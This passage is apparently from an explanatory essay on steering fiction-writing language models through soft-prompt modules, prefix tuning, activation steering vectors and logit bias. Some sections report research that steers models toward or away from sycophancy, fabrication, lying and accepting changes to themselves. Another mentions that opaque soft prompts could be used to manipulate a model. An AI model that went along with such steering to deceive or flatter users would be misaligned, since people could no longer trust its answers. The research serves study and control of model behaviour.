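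The difference is especially clear in a module trained on books about Aztec, Inca and Maya mythology, which reproduced the books' style but not their content. Its sample output has the measured tone of a reference work, comparing different versions of a myth and sorting creation stories under "three main heads". But it turns the god Quetzalcoatl into a goddess who used to be a woman, and makes up much of the family tree.

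Makers chose these samples themselves, however, and seldom showed what the model wrote without the module. The sample for the Shirley Jackson module is about a woman who comes home to a sunny flat and thinks about how much she loves her mother. Little about it suggests Jackson. The maker of a cyberpunk module insists it makes a huge difference, but also tells players to add "[ Genre: Cyberpunk ]" to the author's note, which would change the output by itself.

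The rule about facts has two main exceptions. One is information the model already has, which excludes any world the player invented. According to the *Soft Prompt Guide*, a soft prompt trained on the Harry Potter books will not contain their plots, but it will make the model write about Harry and Hermione, and the model may then use what it learned about them in its original training.

The other exception is anything the training text repeats constantly. NovelAI warns that if a character called Mr. Brown always carries a briefcase in the training text, he may appear whenever a story mentions one. Some players wanted this effect. One made two modules from Jane Austen's novels, one with 100% coverage for players who wanted to live among her characters and one with 30% for those who mainly wanted her style.

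### What a prefix can change

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), Petrov, Torr and Bibi offer a theory that fits much of this. The theory starts from what a prefix does inside a single attention head.

For the token it is processing, the head gives each token j so far a positive score a_j. Dividing a_j by the sum of the scores gives that token's weight. Each token also has a value vector v_j, and the head's output is the weighted average of these. Now add one prefix vector, with score a_0 and value v_0. Its share of the attention is α = a_0 / (a_0 + Σ_j a_j), and

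new weight of token j = (1 − α) × old weight

new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × v_0

All the old weights shrink by the same factor, so if the head gave one word three times as much weight as another, it still does. The output moves towards v_0, which is the same for every story, by an amount that depends on the story.

Suppose the text consists of two tokens, "Ned" and "Mara", with scores of 3 and 1 and values of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The head gives them weights of 75% and 25%, so its output is (3, 1). Fine-tuning can reverse these weights, making the output (1, 3), by changing the parameters that produce the scores.

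A prefix vector with a score of 4 takes half the attention and leaves "Ned" with 37.5% and "Mara" with 12.5%, still three to one. But if its value is (−1, 5), the output is ½ × (3, 1) + ½ × (−1, 5) = (1, 3), exactly as wanted. The trouble comes in a second text, where "Mara" originally has the higher score:

| Text | Old output | Wanted output | Output with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: "Ned" has more weight | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
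| Second: "Mara" has more weight | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (0, 4) |

In the second text, the same push makes the result worse. The prefix produced one right answer without capturing the rule behind it. A longer prefix has several value vectors and could in principle push in different directions at different times. But when Petrov and colleagues examined trained prefixes, they found that attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input.

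A constant push suits style quite well. In a gothic novel, for example, a slight push towards gloomy words is appropriate on nearly every page. But a constant push does not suit a rule that depends on the situation, such as one about when Ned can hear what someone is saying.

### Selecting a skill or learning one

Petrov and colleagues tested the idea on very small models. They trained one to sort ten digits in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Fine-tuning all its weights gave 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix gave 0%, because the model kept attending to the smallest digits first.

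Another model was trained on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each. With nothing to indicate which task to do, it did the right one about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for a single task raised this to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model with the same four skills, a prefix could combine two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. A prefix reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, counting how often each digit appeared.

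A base model writing fiction is in a similar position to the model with four tasks. It has learned to write romances, thrillers and ghost stories, so it could continue "Mara opened the letter" as any of the three, and a module selects one. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use probability theory to reach a related conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat any prompt as evidence about the task, much as a header is evidence about the kind of story, and find that some new tasks require changing the weights.

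A simple objection is that large models have dozens of layers, and the first layer's output feeds into the second. Petrov and colleagues agree that a prefix in one layer can change the attention pattern in the next, and that such effects become more complicated with depth. They argue that a prefix remains an inefficient way to learn. To show this, they compared it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small trained update to a weight matrix W:

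W_new = W + B × A

Here B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so they contain far fewer numbers than W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-1 LoRA has one column and one row, or 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On the counting task, a rank-1 LoRA reached 92% in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters got 0%. Petrov and colleagues point out that these are toy problems, and it remained unclear how far the limits apply to large models.

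The theory also can't fully explain why modules are bad at facts, because it covers written prompts too. Words at the start of the context are a prefix, yet "Ned is deaf in his left ear" works reasonably well in a lorebook. The vectors don't lack capacity either. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. By adjusting a single free vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

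The more likely reason is that training, with room for only 20 vectors, mostly captures what appears often. Each step adjusts the vectors to improve the model's predictions for a random 256-token piece of a novel. Sentence rhythm and vocabulary help with almost every piece, and the heroine's name helps with every scene she is in. A fact that the author mentions twice helps with only one or two pieces out of thousands, and at 30% coverage training may well skip both. Frequency would also explain why training captured Gretchen and Mr. Brown's briefcase, which are facts but appear as often as a habit of style.

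### Competition with the story

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, doubt that fixed attention patterns are the main problem in modern models. In their experiments, prefix tuning changed the attention patterns of large models considerably and still gave poor results. They attribute the poor results to the share α from the formula above. Attention is split between the prefix and the text, so a strong prefix leaves little for the text, and a long text leaves little for the prefix.

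Suppose each of a module's 20 vectors gets five times the score of an average story token, so together they count as much as 100 story tokens. After 100 tokens of story, the module gets half of the attention. After 2,000 tokens, which nearly fill Sigurd's context, it gets less than 5%. A real attention head doesn't score tokens this evenly, but the module's share should still generally shrink as the story grows.

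If so, a module is strongest at the start of a story and gradually fades, even though it never leaves the context. OccultSage's favourite tests, a blank prompt and single sentences, would show its strongest effect. The *Soft Prompt Guide* describes the other extreme, where a player loads a dark fantasy module and pastes in a few paragraphs of the guide, and the model goes on writing about language models.

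Wang and colleagues' remedy is to take the prefix out of the competition. In place of prefix vectors, they add a separate term to the head's normal output:

new output = old output + φ(q) × M

Here q is the vector the head uses to score other tokens, φ is a simple fixed function, and M is a trained matrix. Because nothing divides this term by the length of the text, it doesn't shrink as the text grows. They compared it with a prefix of 32 vectors and with LoRA on three classification tests, training on only one example of each category. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

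| Model and test | Prefix tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, GoEmotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, DBpedia | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, BigBench | 21.3 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GoEmotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, DBpedia | 82.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, BigBench | 52.0 | 61.4 | 76.6 |

Prefix tuning came last every time. But the new method's success does not prove the diagnosis, because the method also replaced the prefix with a more flexible matrix, and either change could have raised the scores.

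These results seem to conflict with those of Lester and colleagues, who found that prompt tuning caught up with full fine-tuning as models grew. But *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey, reports that this happens at around 10 billion parameters, and both models in the table are smaller than that. Lester and colleagues could also use many more examples. By the survey's threshold, Sigurd (6 billion parameters) was too small for prompt tuning to match fine-tuning, and Euterpe (13 billion) was just large enough. The survey also reports that an 11-billion-parameter model did equally well with 5 vectors or 150, so NovelAI's 20 may have been enough. All of these tests had right answers, however, so the findings may not apply to learning a prose style.

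### Vectors that are not words

An author's note is easy to inspect. If it contains "quiet, grieving", a player can see why the story has turned sad and delete a word. It may be possible to inspect a module in the same way, by looking up the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to each of its vectors.

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (2023) that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. The word nearest to a learned vector may therefore be far from it and a poor guide to what the vector does. Players had no practical way to remove Mr. Brown's briefcase from a module except to edit the books and train again.

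This is why OccultSage wanted every published module to come with a list of its sources, its step count and an unedited sample. The list let other players rebuild the module or change its sources, and it was their best guide to what the module contained. Bailey and colleagues point to a more serious risk, that someone could use an unreadable soft prompt to manipulate a model. NovelAI's players regularly loaded module files made by strangers, but in a private story the worst likely outcome was unwelcome text.

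*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) trains learned prefixes, which can steer a model more strongly than words, to find out what the model can be made to do. It demonstrates the method in language, chess and pathfinding. The method might reveal abilities that stay hidden under ordinary questioning.

### What replaced modules

NovelAI was looking for something stronger than prompt tuning as early as 2021. Its developers tried small neural networks they called hypernetworks, which modify the model's intermediate vectors while it runs, somewhat like activation addition. In early tests, according to the company's 2022 post, these had a "much stronger influence" than its existing modules. The more elaborate versions slowed the model so much that a larger model without one was faster and better.

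The company planned to use the results in "AI Modules V2". NovelAI lists Sigurd and Euterpe as compatible with Modules V2 but doesn't explain what Modules V2 are, so it is unclear whether players ever used hypernetworks for text. NovelAI did use hypernetworks in its image generator, after the developers tried a learned embedding like those in the text modules and found that it could learn very little.

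Players can no longer train modules. NovelAI's *Modules* calls them a legacy tool. Existing custom modules work only with Sigurd and Euterpe, and each works only on the model it was trained for. An unofficial *Glossary* says that NovelAI abandoned modules in favour of better training and the selective use of LoRAs. It identifies the Instruct module, which handles requests in curly braces, as one of these LoRAs.

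The other add-ons for Clio and Kayra also perform functions instead of imitating authors. To help a story get started, NovelAI automatically loads one called Openings when the context is shorter than 200 tokens. It loads another, Pedia, for writing lists of attributes. The closest to an old style module is Prose Augmenter, which makes descriptions richer. NovelAI advises using it in moderation, because the writing can become too flowery and drift away from the plot.

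None of this work tested whether a LoRA imitates an author better than a soft prompt does. Wang and colleagues tested models on classification, Petrov and colleagues tested them on digits, and NovelAI published no figures for its hypernetworks. There are still good reasons to expect a LoRA to be stronger. It can change which words the model attends to, and it applies to every token without competing for attention, so a long story should not dilute it in the same way. *Dataset Cleaning Guidelines* also says that modules have a weaker effect than fine-tuning the underlying model.

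Stronger methods are also riskier. Petrov and colleagues note that full fine-tuning can destroy skills a model already has, while a prefix leaves them intact, and removing the prefix restores the original model. A LoRA is also removable, but while active it can change the model much more than a prefix can. NovelAI saw a related problem when fine-tuning an image model on a small set of examples made it worse at generalising.

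The change also moved control from NovelAI's customers to the company. In 2021, anyone with enough Anlas could train Sigurd on an obscure favourite author. With Kayra, a player who wants the same author has to put the name in the story header and hope that the books were in the model's training data.

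## Activation addition: steering inside the model

In activation addition, the software adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations partway through the network while the model writes. Researchers call this list a steering vector, and hobbyists usually call it a control vector. Unlike a style module, it can work without competing with the story for the model's attention. Making one doesn't require a training run, because it can be enough to subtract the model's activations on one text from its activations on a contrasting text. But the software needs access to the model's internals, so in practice players use the method on models they run themselves.

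### Subtracting one text from another

Between one layer and the next, the largest version of GPT-2, which made AI Dungeon famous, represents each token as 1,600 numbers. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steered this model as follows:

1. Choose two short texts that differ in the wanted property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens.
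2. Run the model on each text and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first.
4. Multiply the difference by a strength setting, c.
5. Run the model on the user's text, add the result at the same layer, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

If h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two texts, and h is the activation for the user's text, then

v = h₊ − h₋

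new h = h + c × v

The subtraction cancels much of what the two texts have in common, such as being in English, and leaves mostly the difference between them.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token, and the rest of the network uses the first as the logit of "smiled" and the second as the logit of "cried". A sad text gives (1, 4) and a cheerful one gives (3, 1), so subtracting the cheerful from the sad gives v = (−2, 3). After "Mara opened the letter. She", the activations are (2, 1).

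| Strength c | Activations after adding c × v | Chance of "cried" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 27% |
| 0.05 | (1.9, 1.15) | 32% |
| 0.5 | (1, 2.5) | 82% |
| 2 | (−2, 7) | 99.99% |

A player would hardly notice the vector at a strength of 0.05, but at 2 the model can write almost nothing except the words the vector favours. In a real model, many more layers process the result, so the same vector can favour "cried" after "She" and "cold" after "The kitchen was".

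With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, GPT-2 continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Turner and colleagues also tried adding a wedding vector at different layers. It worked best at the sixth, where over 90% of outputs contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon", compared with about 2% without the vector. This test doesn't measure the quality of the text. One published wedding vector was made from the sentence "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation. With it, the model wrote about a programme on "how you're supposed to talk about weddings", so the vector may have carried over part of the sentence as well as its topic.

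Turner and colleagues also tried using a vector to make OPT, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, write less toxic text. The vector lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while a prompt raised it to 0.200. Both made the text less fluent, raising a disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8 with the vector and to 54.3 with the prompt. The prompting figures came from an earlier study, and a better prompt might have closed the gap. Still, a vector has the advantage of not depending on a base model following instructions.

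### From one pair to many

Two texts nearly always differ in more ways than intended. If the sad text is a letter from a hospital and the cheerful one is a postcard from a friend, the difference will include hospitals and formal language as well as sadness. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with this by averaging over many pairs, so that accidental differences tend to cancel:

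v = (1/N) × Σ_i [a(question_i, wanted answer) − a(question_i, opposite answer)]

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" computes each steering vector from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer "A" and the other with "B". One answer shows the target behavior and the other doesn't. The vector is the difference between their activations at the answer letter, averaged over all pairs. One of the paper's seven vectors was for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In one test, Llama 2 Chat was told that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With the vector added, the model called this a great idea, and with the vector subtracted, it warned about sugar and fat.

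The two methods also add the vector in different places. Turner and colleagues add it at the start of the text, so it affects later words only through attention, and its effect would presumably fade over a long story, much as a header's does. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the prompt, so the vector is as strong on page 50 as on page 1.

Panickssery and colleagues criticise the single-pair method for working on some behaviours but not others and for depending too much on the prompt. Their own method wasn't uniform either. The table gives results for four of the seven behaviours, as the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing the behaviour:

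| Behaviour | Neither | Vector only | System prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 57% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Making things up | 54% | 78% | 52% | 87% |
| Preferring quick rewards | 49% | 66% | 81% | 94% |
| Sycophancy | 63% | 60% | 67% | 63% |

For five of the seven behaviours, the vector and the system prompt together had the largest effect. A player could therefore reasonably use a vector to strengthen an instruction. The sycophancy vector failed in this test but did change the model's written answers, so a vector that works in one format may not work in another.

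The vectors made little difference to the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This is only partly reassuring for a writer, because the test doesn't measure prose quality. In open-ended answers, larger multipliers made the writing worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so Panickssery and colleagues kept to a moderate range.

### Too little and too much

The strength setting lets a player ask for more or less of something without rewording anything. Vogel, in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a blog post from early 2024, demonstrates this with an honesty vector. Mistral-7B-Instruct had to explain to a boss why it was late for work after a party:

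| Strength | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Apologises and mentions "unforeseen circumstances" |
| −0.3 | Says it stayed out late at a "social gathering" |
| −1.5 | Claims the party was a work event |
| −2 | Claims the sky was green and mentions a secret weapon, which is a pencil |
| +3 | Repeats that a global pandemic has caused a global pandemic |

A prompt telling the model to be untruthful also produced a plausible lie, but Vogel saw no easy way to ask for a slightly stronger or weaker one.

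The last row shows the typical failure, in which the text gets stuck in a loop. One likely reason is that the later layers learned to work with activations in a certain range, and a large vector takes them outside it. Another is feedback. Each steered word becomes part of the context, which then pushes the next word the same way as the vector does. Vechtomova, French and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, found that a vector held at constant strength builds up in this way until the passage becomes repetitive. They reduced it gradually:

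s(t) = ½ × (1 + cos(πt / 200))

Here t is the number of tokens written so far. The vector has its full strength at the first token, half at token 100 and none from token 200 on.

For preventing drift, a vector's main advantage over a prompt is that it doesn't fade, but in their experiment they had to weaken it over time to keep the prose readable. A story program could restart the schedule on every turn, returning the vector to its initial strength for each new paragraph. The earlier steered paragraphs would still be in the context, though, and might cause the same build-up more slowly. Their passages, at only 400 tokens, were too short to show whether this would happen.

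The right strength depends on the vectors and the model. A setting of 2 was moderate for Vogel's vectors, while Vechtomova and colleagues used 6 on vectors scaled to a length of 1. In their experiments, Mistral 7B changed abruptly at a lower strength than Llama 3.1 8B. Players have to find the limit by trial and error, and a setting that works for a short test may be too strong for a long scene.

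### What hobbyists built

Vogel's post came with repeng, a small library that makes a vector in about a minute. Willison recommended the post in *Representation Engineering* in February 2024 for its "delightfully clear explanation". To make a happiness vector, the user pairs an instruction to act extremely happy with one to act extremely sad, each followed by the same collection of unfinished sentences. At each of several layers, the library then finds the main direction in which the activations differ. This method relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, so with a base model a player would probably do better to contrast two pieces of prose.

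One of Vogel's vectors contrasted creative, unpredictable stories with normal ones. Asked for a story about an idol, the unsteered model wrote about a fan of a Korean pop group. With the vector, it wrote about a being worshipped by a chanting crowd in white robes. Vogel still didn't care for the prose but found the idea more interesting and thought the story kept up the tension better. The comparison used one story for each setting, chosen to illustrate the method.

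llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, made vectors practical for players. Its *cvector-generator* makes new vectors, and a later release added vector support to the model types that still lacked it. Users of another program, ExLlamaV2, had to add the feature themselves, and one of them wrote a wrapper called *Creative Writing Control Vectors Integration for ExLlamaV2*.

A hobbyist called jukofyork made the vectors that this wrapper loads. Each vector fits only the model it came from, so jukofyork made sets for many models. The repository, *control vectors*, lists files for eight axes. Three concern style (language, storytelling, and character focus). The other five run from optimism to nihilism, compassion to sadism, humility to narcissism, empathy to sociopathy, and honesty to Machiavellianism.

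Instruction-tuned models tend to play villains badly, as Jun and colleagues found in their role-play tests. A sadism vector can make a cruel character more convincing, but the software adds it to every token, including those about other characters. If Mara's landlord is the villain, the same vector may make Ned cruel too.

An experiment by Vogel shows that a vector's effect may not be limited to one person. Vogel made an honesty vector from prompts about the model's own honesty, but it also changed the model's opinion of somebody else. When asked whether someone who wanted to know how to avoid prison had honest intentions, the model answered yes with the vector added and no with it subtracted. A player could apply the sadism vector only to the landlord's lines, but would have to switch it on and off by hand or write a program to do it.

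*Creative writing control vectors v3.0* also includes "de-bias" vectors, which are meant to cancel a model's own leaning on an axis, such as a preference for hopeful endings, before the player pushes it in either direction. Players can load several at once. In *A very quick test using wizard-lm-2:8x22b and temperature = 0*, jukofyork compared a desert fantasy written without vectors with one written using all eight de-bias vectors. The unsteered version opens in a place "where the golden dunes kissed the azure sky", the kind of phrase that players wanted to get rid of. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the differences between the stories. But one prompt isn't enough to tell how often the vectors help, or which of the eight caused the differences.

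In *Control vector discussion*, a user reports removing clichés from Command R+ in this way. A vector made for ordinary stories worked and stayed coherent in stress tests, but it had no effect on clichés in erotic fiction. A second vector made for those clichés had the side effects of making the model more inclined to write sexual material and making the text incoherent. The user thought the model had seen too little variety in that genre to have anything to write without the stock phrases. If that is right, a vector can steer a model only towards a way of writing that the model has already learned.

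Players also wondered how precise a vector could be. In *Question from Reddit*, softwareweaver passed on a question about whether one could enforce the rule "Do not write complex sentences or use dependent clauses." A player could contrast simple prose with complex prose and use the difference to make short sentences more common. There would still be exceptions, because adding a vector changes the probabilities of words but does not check the finished sentence. A rule that applied only to Ned's dialogue would be even harder to enforce, because a fixed vector does not change with the speaker.

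### A test on strange fiction

Most research on steering uses questions and short answers, but Vechtomova and colleagues wanted literary prose that makes ordinary things seem strange, as in the films of Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. They worked with Claude Opus 4.6 to write 60 pairs of passages, each describing the same situation once plainly and once in this style. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired passages to get a steering vector for layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the steered stories from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

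The stories became stranger suddenly rather than gradually as the vector's strength increased. From a strength of 2 to 6, the prose became more literary, but its strangeness stayed between 1.2 and 1.6. Between strengths of 7.5 and 8, strangeness jumped from 2.5 to 3.5, while coherence fell from 3.8 to about 2.7. No setting produced stories that were both very strange and coherent. Subtracting the vector made the prose flat and colourless.

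To separate strangeness from literary style, Vechtomova and colleagues made more vectors from pairs of literary passages in which only one passage contained an impossible event. Used alone at layer 14, these vectors had no visible effect at low strength and produced loops at high strength, such as "The street light is a copy. She is a copy." They worked much better when combined with the original vector at a strength of 6. Strangeness scores were mostly between 2.0 and 3.3, and coherence generally stayed above the level at which the single vector had broken down. One story describes Emily staring at a cliff for hours, then continues, "They said the cliff was not there."

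Turner and colleagues had suggested that vectors might combine qualities that rarely appear together in training data, such as eloquence and mathematics. This result is encouraging for that idea, and it also shows that two vectors can interact in ways that testing each alone would not reveal. The useful range of strengths was narrow. When the second vector reached a strength of 5, some stories collapsed into phrases like "The sound of the sound of the sound".

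The researchers also prompted the unsteered model to write fragmented, experimental prose, and it used familiar devices, including ellipses, lower-case letters and broken sentences. The steered model tended to write complete sentences that contradicted each other. But the unsteered model's prompts had asked for fragmentation. It would have been fairer to prompt it for calm, grammatical prose in which something impossible happens.

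Six people read 16 stories without knowing how the researchers had produced them. They rated the stories for strangeness out of 5, and the averages were 3.75 for stories with two vectors, 3.46 for prompted stories, 2.04 for stories with one vector and 1.42 for unsteered stories. They found all four kinds easy to follow. In direct comparisons with prompted stories, they chose the story with two vectors as stranger 16 times out of 24. With so few readers, the small gap between two vectors and prompting could easily be chance. The larger gap between two vectors and one is more convincing, and it also appears in the automatic scores.

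### Prompting against vectors on 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest early comparison of vectors with prompts. The task was to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated request. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they used ten requests and limited the answers to 128 tokens. The methods that learned from examples had 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without.

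A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for answering the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gets no credit for fluent text that ignores the concept or for a page that just repeats "bridge". For methods with a strength setting, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, used half of the requests to choose the best one, and scored it on the other half.

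| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT: small trained change to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LoRA: small trained change to weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1: one trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

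Prompting had the highest average and was the only method in the table that did much better on the larger model. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, scored fairly close to prompting on the smaller model but only half as high on the larger one. The simple difference, the method nearest to activation addition as hobbyists use it, scored about a quarter as high as prompting. Increasing the strength made every steering method worse at answering the request, the trade-off players had noticed.

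The difference method detected concepts very well, scoring 0.94 at telling texts with a concept from texts without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direction can therefore work well for detecting a concept but poorly for steering the model toward it.

The design may also have disadvantaged this method. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, while the Gemma model under test wrote those without it. Subtracting one average from the other gives the concept plus whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by using the same question in both halves of each pair.

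Sparse autoencoders, at the bottom of the table, are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature is a direction, and some correspond to recognisable topics. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one means. Wu and colleagues used existing labels generated by a language model, and acknowledged that bad labels explained at least part of the low score.

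In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked for better labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and searched for features of Gemma-2-9B that were active in posts with a particular tag. They also checked whether each feature affected the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. To steer, they fixed the feature at a high value while the model wrote. On several forums, the average score came close to the roughly 0.6 that LoRA had achieved in *AxBench*, but prompting still did better.

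This was a large improvement, though the comparison isn't direct. The prompting scores rose too, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to act on than many of the original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also started from features and kept those with a good match, whereas in *AxBench* each method had to produce a concept that someone else had chosen. A player may well find a feature for baseball, but may not find one for Ned's particular dry humour.

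They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. They also point out that prompting had a built-in advantage because the models had been trained to follow prompts. The toxicity results on OPT suggest the ranking could differ for base models, but neither *AxBench* nor the reply tested any.

Neither paper tested long fiction. An answer of 128 tokens is shorter than many single turns of a story, and a three-point fluency score doesn't separate good prose from merely correct prose. It is also easier to judge whether an answer includes baseball than whether Mara's grief stays believable for 50 turns. Trying a prompt first makes sense for a player with a recent instruction-tuned model, but these scores don't show how well a vector would work over an evening's play.

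### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, come closer to the problem of keeping a character. They had three instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including bard, ghost and consultant, and again as themselves. They averaged the activations for each role and calculated

assistant axis = average as itself − average over all fully played roles

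The axis measures how much a model is behaving like its usual assistant self. The main direction along which the roles differed was nearly the same in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other.

Moving a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on a character. When Qwen was told to play a debugger and asked its name, it normally introduced itself as Qwen, a language model. With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more, it called itself "C-17" and prayed to the god of the code. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose.

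This could help a player whose characters keep sounding like an assistant, but only in moderation. The other end of the axis is an average of hundreds of roles and contains nothing specific to Mara. If the player steers too far toward it, a tired nurse and a village beekeeper might both start talking like oracles.

Lu and colleagues took the axis from instruction-tuned models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end led to completions with more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The assistant apparently developed partly from helpful human characters that the base model had already learned. A player could use the axis on a base model too, but there it would change what kind of person was speaking.

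Lu and colleagues also measured how far models moved along the axis in conversations of up to 15 turns. Models without a role stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved away when users talked about emotional problems or asked about the model's nature. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position.

This helps explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw characters fade faster in conversations about practical tasks. Lu and colleagues found that how-to questions and other limited tasks kept models near the assistant end, while requests for a particular authorial voice moved them away from it. If Mara's player keeps stopping the story to ask for a summary or a list of names, each request may move the model slightly back toward the assistant end. The result also suggests an easy remedy, which is to write the next message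 as part of the story.

A model's style also depends on who it is talking to. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate for 20 turns. When copies of the same model debated each other, they sounded much like other models at first and gradually settled into a style of their own. When different models debated, their styles grew more alike, and some models influenced their partners much more than others did. Ko and Geiping didn't test steering, but a steering vector of constant strength would have to counteract an influence that changes over the conversation.

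Lu and colleagues have a method that adjusts to such changes, which they call activation capping. It leaves the activations alone as long as the model is close enough to the assistant end, and corrects them when it isn't:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 7, nothing changes. If the model is at 2, the software adds 3 × v to bring it up to 5. Capping acts while each token is being calculated, much sooner than the adaptive reminders that Leins and colleagues tested.

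Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers by nearly 60% when users tried to provoke them by assigning the model a role. It did not lower the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of these tests involved writing fiction, and keeping a model close to its assistant persona would probably make its characters worse.

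A storyteller would want the opposite, a limit on how close the model may come to the assistant. Lu and colleagues note that replacing "min" with "max" in the formula sets such an upper limit, but their experiments use only the lower one. An upper limit might stop Mara from turning into a helpful consultant in the middle of a scene, but the model would still have to get her grief and her brother from the text.

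## Banned tokens and phrase biases

With a phrase bias, the player lists words and the software changes only their scores, after the model calculates them and before the software draws the next token. A ban is the extreme case, in which a listed token can never be drawn. A steering vector changes the scores of thousands of words at once, and the player doesn't choose which ones.

### What a bias does to a word's chances

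The odds of a token are the chance that it comes up divided by the chance that it doesn't. Adding a number b to the token's logit multiplies its odds by e^b:

new odds = old odds × e^b

Suppose "smiled" has a 60% chance of following "Mara opened the letter. She". Its odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A bias of −2 multiplies them by about 0.135, which leaves odds of 0.2 and a chance of about 17%. The other words share the remaining 83% in the same proportions as before. A ban would set the chance of "smiled" to zero.

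| Chance without bias | Bias −5 | Bias −2 | Bias +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 1% | 17% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.007% | 0.14% | 7% |

As the first row shows, a bias that would make an ordinary word rare may hardly affect a word the model is almost certain to write. If the software applies temperature after the bias, the factor becomes e^(b/T), so the same bias is stronger at a lower temperature.

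OpenAI calls this setting logit bias and supports it only on some models. It uses a value of −100 to keep a word out, which multiplies the word's odds by about 4 × 10^(−44) and in theory amounts to a ban.

Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post from GPT-3's first months, describes asking the model for the capital of France. Without a bias, the token " Paris" had a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowered this to about 20%, close to what the formula predicts, but " Paris" was still the most likely token, so GPT-3 still produced it at temperature 0. With a bias of −10, GPT-3 produced " paris", which it can build from the tokens " par" and "is". When Latitude penalised " par" as well, the output was that France is a country.

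AI Dungeon used the same setting to let players ban words. Some players banned "suddenly" because they associated it with their character getting killed. The software gave a bias of −100 to every version of the word that was a single token (" suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly"). Latitude also blocked tokens from its own lists, depending on the game's safety settings.

### NovelAI's options

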